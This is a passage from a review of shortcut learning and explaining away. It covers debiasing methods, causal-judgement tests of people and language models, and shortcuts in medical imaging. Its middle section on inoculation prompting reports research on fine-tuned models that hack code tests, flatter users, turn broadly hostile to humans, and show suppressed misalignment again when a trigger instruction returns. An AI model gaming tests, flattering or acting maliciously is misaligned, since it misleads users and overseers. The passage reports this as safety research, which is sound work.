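He and colleagues trained three language models on two standard datasets, MultiNLI and SNLI. The debiased models did significantly better than ordinary ones on two challenge sets and still performed reasonably well on the original test sets. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (2019) tried a wider variety of ways to combine the models and tested them in more domains. It reports better results than earlier methods on VQA-CP, a set of questions about images in which the common answers differ between training and test. The shortcuts it considers involve features that are essential to the task, so deleting those features would not work. For example, a model can't answer a question about an image without reading the question, even though the question alone often suggests an answer.

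Both methods require someone to know the shortcut. *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (2020) addresses the case where nobody has identified it, and *Fighting Bias with Bias* (2023) proposes amplifying a dataset's biases to make models more robust. A researcher who doesn't know the shortcut could train a deliberately weak model and treat whatever it learns as the shortcut. But if the weak model also learns part of the core feature, it blocks the main model from learning that part too. On an exception to the shortcut where the weak model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the main model's push toward that label is 0.1 instead of 0.9.

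### Agents that learn to produce explanations

An explanation can also identify the feature responsible for the outcome. In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2022) trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions. Each agent moved around a simulated room with four objects and earned a reward for choosing the odd one out.

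In one experiment, agents were rewarded for choosing the object that was unique in colour, shape and texture, so all three features predicted the reward perfectly. At test, one object was unique in colour, another in shape and a third in texture, so an agent's choice showed which feature it relied on. Agents trained on reward alone preferred colour, the easiest feature. Other agents also had to predict short texts that described the objects or explained why a choice was right or wrong. Each agent's texts mentioned only one of the three features, and the agent chose the object unique in that feature more than 85% of the time, whichever feature it was.

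The explanations didn't change how the features related to the reward, and the agents received none at test. Lampinen and colleagues found that agents benefited only when they had to predict the explanations. Receiving them as an extra input did not help, probably because an agent can ignore an input more easily than a target it must predict. Predicting an explanation adds an error that the agent can reduce only by representing the named feature, so it probably works by making that feature more available. In the earlier experiment by Hermann and Lampinen, a network that had to report both features likewise represented both. A product of experts works differently, by lowering the error that a shortcut could correct.

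Explanations drawn at random from other rooms did not help, and ones that ignored what the agent was doing helped much less. Agents that reconstructed the whole image without receiving explanations still did not master the ordinary odd-one-out task, even though reconstruction provides more information.

In a harder version, the feature that earned the reward changed from one episode to the next, and the agent had a magic wand that could change one object's colour, shape or texture. It could use the wand in three trials to find out which feature mattered, before a fourth trial worth ten times as much. Agents learned to run these experiments only when they were trained with explanations. Such an experiment separates cues that would otherwise occur together, as a trial with the light alone does in conditioning. However, the evidence comes from variations on one kind of task, most comparisons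 used three to five training runs, and a program generated the explanations.

### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Inoculation prompting uses an instruction as the rival explanation during fine-tuning, the further training of an existing language model on a smaller set of examples. If the examples contain unwanted behaviour, researchers add an instruction that asks for it to each training prompt, and leave the instruction out when they use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, tested the idea independently. Both teams published their work in October 2025 under the main title *Inoculation Prompting*.

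In the simplest experiment, Tan and colleagues rewrote the answers to school mathematics problems in Spanish and in capital letters, so the two traits always occurred together. They fine-tuned models on these answers with the system prompt (the standing instruction before a conversation) "You always speak in Spanish", with an instruction to write in capitals, or with neither. Then they gave the models unrelated requests under a neutral system prompt.

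GPT-4.1 inoculated against Spanish almost always answered in English and often still used capitals. When inoculated against capitals, it answered in Spanish without them. The table gives the share of answers with exactly one of the two traits for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The neutral prompt described the model as a helpful assistant, and one version also included an instruction to be concise.

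| Fine-tuning | Neutral prompt: English capitals | Neutral prompt: ordinary Spanish | "Be concise": English capitals | "Be concise": ordinary Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No inoculation | 1% | 3% | 2% | 0% |
| Against Spanish | 35% | 4% | 75% | 0% |
| Against capitals | 0% | 100% | 0% | 96% |

Spanish and capital letters always appeared together in the training examples, so the instruction determined which of the two traits the model carried over. But inoculating against Spanish worked far better with one neutral prompt than with the other, and it also made GPT-4.1 learn capitalisation less strongly.

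A further experiment shows that the instruction's effect depends on what the model has already learned to associate with it. Tan and colleagues first trained a model to speak German as "Alice" and Spanish as "Bob", then trained it on German answers under the prompt "You are Alice". The model still spoke Spanish as Bob, whereas the same training under a neutral prompt made it speak German as Bob too. Without the first stage, "You are Alice" did not prevent this. The result resembles forward blocking, since "Alice" limits what the model learns from German answers only if the model already predicts German from that name. A similar experiment with capitals and Spanish gave a weaker effect for one of the two names.

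### Broad misalignment and false shortcuts

In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on a narrow fault also changes its behaviour elsewhere. For example, a model trained to write insecure code begins to express hostility to humans in unrelated conversations. Tan and colleagues produced this effect with datasets of insecure code, reward hacking (gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task) and unpopular tastes in art and music. In all three cases, adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced misaligned answers to eight open-ended questions. The models still showed the narrow behaviour they had learned, even when prompted without the instruction.

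*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports rates of emergent misalignment for three models with 6.9 billion weights each, two of them pretrained on data chosen to encourage good behaviour. Strong inoculation cut the rates from 6.6–7.3% to 0.2–0.3%.

Wichers and colleagues studied reward hacking in code by fine-tuning Qwen 2 7B on programs that returned the answer to the one visible test and would fail on almost any other input. A solution counted as correct only if it also passed two hidden tests. All four inoculation prompts reduced hacking and increased the number of correct solutions compared with ordinary fine-tuning. With two of them, the model solved more problems than before fine-tuning, although every training example was a hack. Wichers and colleagues suggest that the model still learned code syntax and how to follow instructions from the hacked programs.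 All four prompts also did better than ordinary fine-tuning followed by a request for a general solution at test time.

They also tested shortcut learning directly by training Llama 3 8B to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, every review that mentioned ambiance scored 3 or 4, and every other review scored 0 to 2. The test set reversed this correlation. Stating in the training prompt that ambiance reviews have higher sentiment recovered most of the accuracy lost to the spurious correlation. Stating the same about food or shoe size worked much less well. The instruction therefore had to describe the actual shortcut, so someone had to know what it was, as in product-of-experts debiasing.

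### What the prompt leaves to learn

Wichers and colleagues attribute the effect to a loss of optimisation pressure. If the instruction already makes the model hack the tests, training doesn't need to change the model to produce that behaviour. Tan and colleagues give much the same account, in which the instruction makes the examples less surprising. They also use the term "explaining away" for their hypothesis about emergent misalignment, which is that the instruction accounts for the apparent malice in the data, so training is less likely to make the model malicious in general. Wichers and colleagues don't use the term, so applying it to their results is an interpretation. Neither team measured whether a belief in one cause fell when a rival cause appeared.

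Wichers and colleagues turn their account into a formula. On their assumptions, the change in a trait when the instruction is absent is

k × (level in the training data − level the instruction already elicits),

where k is the share of the learning that carries over from prompts with the instruction to prompts without it. Suppose answers in the training data score 80 out of 100 for flattery, and the original model scores 10 by default and 60 when told to flatter. Ordinary training would raise the default score by 70, to 80. If k is 1, inoculated training would raise it by only 20, to 30. This has the same form as the delta rule, with the level already elicited in place of the prediction.

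The formula implies that instructions which elicit more of the unwanted behaviour before training should protect better against it. Across the prompts Wichers and colleagues tried, the correlation between elicitation and protection was 0.90 for the restaurant reviews, 0.69 for toxic replies, and 0.57 for both reward hacking in the model Mixtral and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user).

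It also predicts when inoculation will block something useful. In one test, the training answers were playful and brief, and an instruction to be brief removed almost all of the learned brevity but preserved most of the playfulness. In another, the answers were empathetic and playful, and an instruction to be playful prevented the model from learning empathy as well as playfulness, because the instruction already made its answers more empathetic.

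Other results are harder to reconcile with an account based on meaning. None of the instructions made Qwen 2 hack tests before fine-tuning, yet they protected it. Perhaps the model learned early in fine-tuning what the instruction meant, which would tie the hacking to the instruction. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues trained a model on lists of numbers written by another model that had been told to love owls. The trained model named the owl as its favourite animal 25% of the time, up from 10%. The instruction "You love owls" prevented this, and so did an instruction to hate owls, but one to love birds did not. The word "owls" seems to have mattered more than whether the instruction explained the preference.

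### Behaviour tied to the prompt

In the rival account, the model learns the unwanted behaviour in full but shows it only when something like the training instruction is present. Researchers call this conditionalization, and it corresponds to a small k in the formula. If k were 0.2, an irrelevant instruction that elicits no flattery would give a score of 24, lower than the 30 in the example above. But a small k also reduces every wanted trait, so a fall in unwanted behaviour is weak evidence of explaining away unless the model still shows the wanted traits.

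In one test with GPT-4.1 mini, Wichers and colleagues estimated k for 32 combinations of traits, data and instructions, and found it consistently close to 1, though somewhat lower for large effects. Irrelevant instructions about programming style also protected much less than instructions to hack did. Conditionalization therefore can't account for all of their results.

Conditionalization has a larger role in other experiments. In replications of seven set-ups from the two papers, mostly with smaller models, irrelevant instructions suppressed some traits in most set-ups, though not in the experiment with Spanish and capitals. The real inoculation prompts often suppressed wanted traits along with unwanted ones. Rephrasing the instruction in thousands of ways, so that no fixed wording could serve as a trigger, usually restored the wanted trait but also brought back part of the unwanted one.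 The researchers concluded that conditionalization explains part of the effect, to a degree that varies with the set-up, and that effective inoculation still acts mainly on the unwanted trait.

The replications also showed that all learning stops when an instruction specifies everything the examples contain, as "write insecure code" does for a dataset of insecure code, because little remains to learn. This looks like successful inoculation if one measures only the unwanted behaviour.

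Tan and colleagues had already found that their inoculated models gave misaligned answers again when the system prompt called them evil, and sometimes when it only said "You write secure code". They suggest that such models might express the trait only when a trigger is present. Inoculation also made two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested more likely to comply with requests for the unwanted behaviour.

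### Traces inside an inoculated model

A later experiment looked for the suppressed behaviour inside a model. It fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad medical advice and measured how often the model gave misaligned answers to 41 questions unrelated to medicine. The rate was 3.7% in the original model, 37.4% after ordinary fine-tuning, and 3.6% after inoculation with "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Training with unrelated facts, such as "Iceland has no mosquitoes at all", as the system prompt gave a rate of 14.3%.

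The experiment then used a direction in the network's internal activity that separates the misaligned model from the original. Removing this direction from the misaligned model's activity eliminated most of its misaligned answers, so the direction helps cause them. Without a system prompt, the inoculated model sat far from the misaligned one along this direction. Restoring its training instruction moved it about halfway back toward the misaligned model, measured against a model trained on good medical advice, and the bad advice returned. The similarity of its answers to the bad training answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.05 without the instruction to 0.79 with it, compared with 0.77 for the model trained without inoculation.

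This is strong evidence that the model had learned to give bad medical advice and tied it to the instruction, but weaker evidence of hidden general misalignment. On a smaller set of questions, restoring the instruction raised the inoculated model's misalignment to 36.8%, but the same instruction produced 39.7% in the original model, which had never seen the bad advice. In the models trained with unrelated facts, by contrast, a fact about mosquitoes raised misalignment to 22.6%, compared with 0.2% in the original model, and factual sentences that had never appeared in training had a similar effect. Training with an irrelevant instruction had thus created a new trigger, whereas training with the relevant one left general misalignment no higher than that instruction would produce on its own.

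These measurements cover one model and one dataset, and the researcher added some of them after seeing the first results. They also conflict with the finding by Tan and colleagues that inoculated models keep their narrow behaviour without the instruction. Differences in model, dataset or fine-tuning method may explain the conflict, but no experiment has separated their effects.

*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* gives evidence that conditionalization does not fully explain the effect. Instructions that elicited the unwanted trait reduced emergent misalignment more than placebo instructions did, and some of the protection remained when the instruction was present at test. If the model had only learned to show its full misalignment when given the instruction, including the instruction at test should have removed the protection.

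### Less agreement without more correction

Removing a model's reason to learn one response doesn't teach it the right alternative. To study sycophancy, Wichers and colleagues trained Gemma 2B, a small model, on conversations in which the user proposed the greatest common divisor of two numbers and was always right. The training answers praised the user and confirmed the result. Several instructions to treat the user's answer as correct, given during training, made the model less likely to agree with wrong answers later. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

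The original experiments measured how often the model confirmed a wrong answer and how often it solved problems when the user proposed nothing. Neither figure shows whether the model corrects a user who is wrong. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* (2026) measured this on a version of the task rebuilt to prevent shortcuts. It tested 16 instructions in two positions, with four training runs each. Instructions placed after the user's message reduced agreement by 20.9 percentage points on average and by up to 55.3 points, but the model genuinely corrected the user in fewer than 0.6% of its responses in every condition. Instead it refused, gave no usable answer, did not commit itself, or appeared to disagree while keeping the user's wrong answer or reasoning.

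In this study, how strongly an instruction elicited sycophancy beforehand was also only a weak predictor of its effect. The failure is compatible with inoculation reducing the pressure to learn to agree with users. In the original version of the task, users gave no wrong answers in the training conversations, so the model had no examples of correction to learn from once that pressure was reduced.

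Both original papers tested only fine-tuning on fixed examples. In reinforcement learning, the model's behaviour determines which examples it learns from, so an instruction to misbehave can change the examples as well as what the model learns from them. Wichers and colleagues cite concurrent work by Azarbal and colleagues in which a version of the method reduced reward hacking in that setting.

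## Judgement tests in people and language models

Judgement tests measure explaining away directly, unlike the experiments on inoculation prompting. An experimenter tells a person or a language model that two independent causes can each produce an effect, says whether the effect and one of the causes occurred, and asks how likely the other cause is.

### How people judge rival causes

Psychologists used such tests long before language models existed. Fischhoff and Shaklee (1977), in *Discounting in Multicausal Attribution*, found that people thought a cause was just as likely to have influenced an event when a second possible cause was present. They thought it was less likely when they learned that the second cause had definitely influenced the event.

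Recent comparisons with language models use data from *Failures of explaining away and screening off* (Rehder and Waldmann, 2017). In one experiment, 48 students learned about causes in sociology, economics or weather. In one story, high urbanization and low interest in religion each cause high socioeconomic mobility. The students probably knew little about these subjects, and the direction of each variable differed between participants, so some learned that high urbanization causes low mobility. This made their answers more likely to reflect the instructions instead of earlier beliefs.

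After a test on the causal relations, each student answered 11 questions by moving a slider between 0 and 100. A diagram of the causes stayed on the screen.

| Question | What the students knew | Correct pattern | Students' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is the effect? (3 questions) | Neither, one or both causes are present | Rises with each cause | Correct |
| How likely is a cause? (2) | The other cause is present or absent | No difference | Higher if the other cause is present |
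| How likely is a cause? (3) | The effect is present, and the other cause is present, unknown or absent | Lowest if the other cause is present, highest if it is absent | Correct order, but small differences |
| How likely is a cause? (3) | The effect is absent, and the other cause is present, unknown or absent | Zero if each cause always produces the effect | Well above zero |

The students therefore explained away, but only weakly. They also treated independent causes as if they tended to occur together, an error called a Markov violation. Rehder and Waldmann attribute both results to a "rich-get-richer" bias, in which the presence of one thing makes related things seem more likely. This bias weakens explaining away, as a positive correlation between the causes would.

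Rehder and Waldmann also compared people who read a description of the causal relations with people who saw samples of data. Those who read the description departed further from correct reasoning. A prompt to a language model is also a description, so comparisons between models and these 48 students use the condition in which people reason worse.

### Whether weak explaining away is an error

Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, measure explaining away with the score

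P(A | E present, B absent) − P(A | E present, B present).

A score of zero or less means no explaining away. The students scored about 0.1. The stories gave no base rates or causal strengths, so there is no single correct score for judging whether this is too low.

The psychologists Morris and Larrick made a general version of this point in 1995. They expressed people's assumptions about causes as probabilities and calculated how much belief in one cause should fall when another is present. Most sets of assumptions imply some fall, though its size varies, and a few imply none. In two studies they measured people's assumptions as well as their conclusions, and the results suggested that some apparent biases were coherent inferences from those assumptions.

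The next table shows this reasoning applied to the score. Both causes have a base rate of 0.5 and equal strength. They combine by the noisy-OR rule described earlier, with a leak term for unlisted causes.

| Strength | Leak | Relation between the causes | Belief in A if B is present | Belief in A if B is absent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Independent | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | Independent | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.43 |
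| 0.7 | 0.2 | Independent | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.24 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | A occurs in 60% of cases with B and 40% without | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | Independent | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.09 |

A consistent reasoner could thus score 0.09 by assuming that the causes are fairly weak and that something else often produces the effect. Assuming stronger causes with a mild correlation between them would give a similar score. The students' Markov violations suggest that they assumed such a correlation, although the stories presented the causes as independent. If so, their conclusion was reasonable given their mistaken belief.

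A rival explanation for weak explaining away is that people consider too few possibilities. In the "mutation sampler", a model of human reasoning by Davis and Rehder, a person imagines a series of possible situations, starting with one in which everything is present or everything is absent. Someone who stops after a few situations has imagined too many in which the causes match, so the causes seem correlated and explaining away is weak. Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, fitted this model to the students' answers. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with the answers, slightly higher than the 0.77 for a Bayesian network, and it fit best when it assumed that students imagined about four situations. Because the Bayesian network treated the causes as independent, the comparison does not rule out that students believed the causes were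 correlated.

### Four models and two sets of results

The same study gave the 11 questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini Pro, which newer models have since replaced. Each prompt contained the whole story and one question, to be answered with a number from 0 to 100.

The study's preprint and published version report different results. In the published version, Dettki and colleagues distinguish the fall in belief in a cause when its rival is present from the rise when its rival is absent, which they call augmentation. Only the fall is explaining away in the sense used so far.

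| | Preprint: overall pattern | Published: rival present | Published: rival absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Strongest explaining away | Belief falls slightly | Belief rises strongly |
| Claude 3 Opus | Second strongest | Belief rises | Belief rises strongly |
| Students | Third strongest | Belief falls slightly | Belief rises slightly |
| Gemini Pro | Reversed | Belief falls most | Belief rises by under 2 points |
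| GPT-3.5 | Reversed | Belief rises | Belief rises by under 2 points |

Gemini's results changed most between the two versions. The correlation between its answers and the students' was 0.37 in the preprint and 0.76 in the published version, the highest of the four models. The preprint's example prompt includes reasons why each cause has its effect, for instance that big cities offer many chances for advancement. The published example omits these reasons and describes the variables first. The published version also specifies Gemini 1.5 Pro, whereas the preprint gives no version number. Differences in the prompt or model version could have affected the results, so the ranking of these four models is weak evidence about how well each one explains away.

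The difference also affects how to read the score defined above, which combines the fall and the rise. In the published version, Claude 3 Opus became more confident in a cause after learning that its rival was present. A model that does this can still have a positive score if its confidence rises even more when the rival is absent.

### More than 20 models on the same questions

The 2026 study by Dettki and colleagues gave the questions to more than 20 models and compared them with the same 48 students. It tested three changes to the prompt in every combination, which made eight conditions:

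- The variables had their original names or random strings of ten characters.
- The prompt contained only the story, or also irrelevant text such as placeholder Latin or sentences from a different story.
- The model answered at once or reasoned step by step first.

Most models explained away much more than the students did, and most also treated the two causes as independent when the effect was unknown. Random names make it harder for a model to rely on learned associations about cities or interest rates, or on memorized details of the original experiment, which is old enough to be in the training data of all these models.

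Irrelevant text lowered the explaining-away scores of many models and made Markov violations more common, though they remained less common than among the students. Step-by-step reasoning largely restored the scores. The effects depended strongly on the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered in almost the same pattern in all eight conditions, while the answers of the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite varied a good deal unless it reasoned step by step. No students answered the versions with random names or irrelevant text, so the study cannot show whether people would have done better or worse.

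*Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (Dettki, 2025) gives more detail for the original stories. Of 30 combinations of model and settings, 27 had a positive score and 24 scored above the students' 0.09. Some of the 30 are the same GPT-5 model with different amounts of reasoning or answer detail, so the results are not independent. OpenAI's o3 explained away strongly and had no Markov violations, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did not explain away when it answered directly. Step-by-step reasoning helped that model and Claude 3 Haiku, but it slightly lowered the scores of GPT-4o and o3-mini and worsened Claude 3.5 Haiku's Markov violations. Newer models from the same companies have superseded all of these.

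The slider may explain part of the gap between models and people, but probably not much of it. It started at 50, which may have kept the students' answers near the middle. Their average answers covered a range of 66 points, compared with 95 for GPT-4o in the published 2025 study. Stretching the students' range to match would raise their score only from 0.09 to about 0.13.

A larger part seems to come from different assumptions. Dettki fitted a noisy-OR network to each model's answers. Models that explained away strongly and kept the causes independent had leaks of 0 to 0.1 and causal strengths of 0.75 to 0.99. With a base rate of 0.5, these values imply scores between about 0.34 and 0.50. Models with weak explaining away or Markov violations had leaks of 0.15 to 0.62 and strengths of 0.25 to 0.82, which imply scores between about 0.01 and 0.32.

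In the 2026 study, Dettki and colleagues summarize these assumptions by subtracting the leak from the average causal strength. The result is 1 for an agent that treats the named causes as sufficient for the effect and as its only causes. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to 1, and most models scored higher than the students. The models therefore explain away more than people do largely because they assume the story names every cause. The prompts did not say whether to consider causes outside the story, so neither the models' reading nor the students' is wrong.

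### Finding causes by experiment

In all these tests, the prompt states which things are causes, but other tests require the model to find out. Many use a "blicket detector", a machine from research on children that lights up when the right objects, called blickets, are on it. One blicket is enough to switch it on under an "any" rule, while an "all" rule requires every blicket to be there. *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses* (2022) gave language models an early text version of this test, showing them one machine of each kind and asking which one a new machine resembled.

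The rule determines whether explaining away is appropriate. If A and B together switch on the machine and A then does so alone, B loses support under the "any" rule, as in backward blocking. If A alone leaves the machine off, A cannot be a blicket under the "any" rule, but it still can be under the "all" rule because it may need B. A learner who wrongly assumes the "any" rule could therefore dismiss a real cause.

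In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that language models that chose their own tests reliably worked out "any" rules but failed on "all" rules, a bias they share with human adults. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with six models and 102 adults who could test any combination of four objects for as long as they liked. The researchers replaced the word "blicket" with an invented one, "nexiom", to reduce the influence of earlier research. The table shows how often each learner identified both the exact set of causes and the rule.

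| Learner | "Any" rule | "All" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 94% | 67% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92% |
| GPT-5 mini | 96% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 42% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 100% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 75% | 25% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 46% | 4% |

GPT-5 nearly closed the gap between the rules, and its developer has since released stronger models. The models' percentages are rough because each comes from 24 runs, four for each of six arrangements of the objects.

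The gap in the other models could mean that they assume the "any" rule and explain causes away too readily, or that "all" rules are harder to find. Finding a single object that switches on the machine reveals a lot under the "any" rule, while the "all" rule takes more tests to separate from its alternatives. The adults used 9.6 tests on average for "all" rules and 6.4 for "any" rules. Samiei and colleagues scored only the final answers, so their results do not show how much the belief that one object was a cause weakened when another turned out to work.

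Their experiment also shows that choosing their own evidence helps people. Under the "all" rule, adults who ran their own tests identified the right objects 69% of the time, compared with 45% for adults who watched someone else's tests. A third group proposed tests but saw the results of another person's tests instead, and only 12% of that group were right.

A learner that chooses its own tests can also avoid the informative ones. Someone who is convinced that A is a cause and always includes A will never see what B does alone. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) adapts the blicket task to measure this kind of confirmation bias. For 45 turns, the model alternates between guessing the rule and testing a set of objects. The score compares the number of tests that are incompatible with its current guess to the number that are compatible.

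### Causes that nobody mentions

A network that learns a shortcut gets no list of possible causes, such as the cow and the grass that might each account for an image's label, and it cannot run tests. When a model divides credit between causes in a prompt, its weights stay the same, as with the attention layers discussed earlier, so the result is not evidence that training reduced the weight on a shortcut.

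The strong scores also depend on ignoring unmentioned causes, and any shortcut that developers have not noticed is such a cause. Suppose a patient has a symptom that two diseases always produce, and each disease has a base rate of 0.5. If a test rules out one disease, a model that assumes no other cause will give the other a probability of 1. But if something unmentioned produces the symptom in 40% of patients with neither disease (a leak of 0.4), the correct probability is 0.71. Dettki notes that tasks with real uncertainty about unobserved causes may call for a leak above zero, so a lower explaining-away score can be better.

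Newer tests deliberately include hidden causes. *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) places language-model agents in games where they must find causal relationships despite hidden confounders (unseen common causes), measurement errors and biased samples. These conditions are closer to those in which shortcuts arise, but the agents still learn from what they observe in the game, without changes to their weights.

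Training on causal questions can itself produce shortcuts. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) reports that 17 language models tested in 2024, including GPT-4, performed near chance on Corr2Cause, a set of abstract problems about inferring causes from correlations. Models fine-tuned on these problems failed to generalize when the distribution of problems changed.

*CausalFlip* (2026) studies this problem with yes-or-no questions about causal structure, designed so that a model cannot answer them by matching words and meanings. One set concerns colliders. Models fine-tuned only on the final answers had limited accuracy, which the paper attributes to their relying on spurious links between the wording and the answer. Training on intermediate reasoning steps worked better, and a model trained with one version of this method answered 849 of 1,000 collider questions correctly.

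## Observations on natural data and systems in use

In the experiments with constructed datasets, researchers knew what to test because they had planted the shortcut. With natural data, they usually discover a shortcut after training, when a model does worse in a new place or scores well without information it should need. Some of the best-documented cases come from medical imaging, where hospitals leave marks on their images and differ in how many sick patients they treat.

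### Hospital marks and pneumonia

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested it on new X-rays from both places and from hospitals in Indiana (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*). Geirhos and colleagues cite this classifier as an example of shortcut learning. The share of X-rays labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

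A model trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two hospitals and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a random positive image a higher score than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. A rule that ignored the image and ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate had an AUC of 0.861 on the X-rays from the two training hospitals, because about 92% of the positive X-rays came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the negative ones came from the NIH.

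The network had probably also learned something about lungs. Knowing the hospital can't help rank X-rays that all come from the same one, yet the AUC was still 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. Together with the overall score, these figures imply that the network correctly ranked about 98% of pairs in which the two X-rays came from different hospitals.

To find the cue, Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital each X-ray came from, which it did correctly for more than 99.9% of X-rays from the two training sites. Heatmaps highlighted the metal token mentioned earlier. But on average, 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital, so covering the token would not have removed the shortcut. A network could also distinguish Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency ones with no errors. The researchers noticed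 only after looking through the images that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that one stored its images with inverted colours.

They then varied the pneumonia rate at each hospital while keeping the overall rate at 5% and the number of patients at 20,000.

| Training rate, Mount Sinai | Training rate, NIH | AUC, same hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
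| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the label, the better the network did at the training hospitals and the worse it did in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because that set had only 39 pneumonia cases, but every network trained on an unequal mixture scored lower there than the one trained on the equal mixture.

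### COVID-19 detectors

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way. Their 408 positive images came from a collection built from scientific publications and websites, and their 112,120 negative images came from the NIH. Every difference between the sources therefore matched the label perfectly, and in that situation a shortcut can completely prevent a network from learning the core feature.

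The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Training on Spanish X-rays instead did not close the gap between internal and external tests. The positive and negative Spanish images came from one region, but still from different collections and periods.

DeGrave and colleagues looked for the cues in three ways. Saliency maps, which mark influential pixels, highlighted the lungs in some images but also the image edges and the letters that distinguish left from right. A generative network that turned negative images into positive-looking ones altered the same letters. They also swapped the letters between a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Almost none of 1,000 random patch swaps had as large an effect.

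The generative network also changed the opacity of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, so networks can learn genuine signs of the disease from these images. But DeGrave and colleagues attribute only a minority of their classifiers' performance to such signs. Some of the performance the classifiers retained in Spain may also have come from shortcuts, because both datasets contained differences in how patients were positioned. Testing a classifier at a new hospital can therefore fail to reveal a shortcut that also works there.

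They also tested two other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks generalised no better, and the gap remained when they counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

How people assemble a dataset also affects which shortcuts it contains. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks that were each designed to detect one specific shortcut. The networks detected differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images in COVIDx, an early public dataset from computer scientists, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. This result covers only the shortcuts the networks could recognise.

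### Newer medical image models

Doctors treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) with a chest drain, so a network can learn to detect the drain instead of the condition. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an older network by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues that had an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. Pedersen and colleagues tested MedCLIP, which learned from both X-rays and medical reports, by training linear classifiers on its unchanged image network. The AUC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without.

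The smaller gap does not prove that the newer model is more robust, because the networks and training methods differ. But both groups in the study by Pedersen and colleagues contained healthy and collapsed lungs, so the presence of a drain could not produce a high score within either group. The AUC of 0.812 without drains therefore suggests that the network represents something other than drains that is related to the condition. The AUC for both groups together was 0.839, so comparing images across groups brought no advantage, unlike in the pneumonia study.

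Errors in the annotations could hide a stronger effect. An automatic classifier had labelled the drains in images without pneumothorax, and three of the five images the researchers inspected contained a drain despite a "no drain" label. Pedersen and colleagues also found that confidence on positive images rose only in the network's later layers, as it does with small artificial shortcuts. Confidence rose late both with and without drains, and a collapsed lung is itself a local feature, so the pattern can't show whether the network used the drain or the collapsed lung.

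*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) reviews a test of 20 pathology models on tissue slide images from 34 medical centres. Several models grouped images more strongly by centre than by biological type. According to the review, this alone does not prove that the models' predictions rely on the centre. However, when researchers in that test made the centre correlate with the label, models with more access to technical cues made more errors.

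*RoentMod* (2025) alters real X-rays to test models that detect many conditions at once. Its results suggest that such models may also use one condition as a shortcut for detecting another that often accompanies it. This could work against explaining away. If fluid around the lung accounts for a shadow, a model that has learned only that fluid and pneumonia often occur together might raise its estimate for pneumonia when it should lower it.

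*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists visible shortcut cues, such as surgical marks on skin, and notes that networks can also exploit imaging cues that are not obvious to people.

### Answering without the image

Multimodal models, which accept both text and images, can use the wording of a question as a shortcut. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, removed the images from medical exam questions. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on 743 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on 1,141 questions from the journal *JAMA*. Many of these questions may be answerable from their text alone, and using that text is not a fault.

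A stricter test used 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed could not be answered without the image. Each had five options, so random guessing would get about 20% right.

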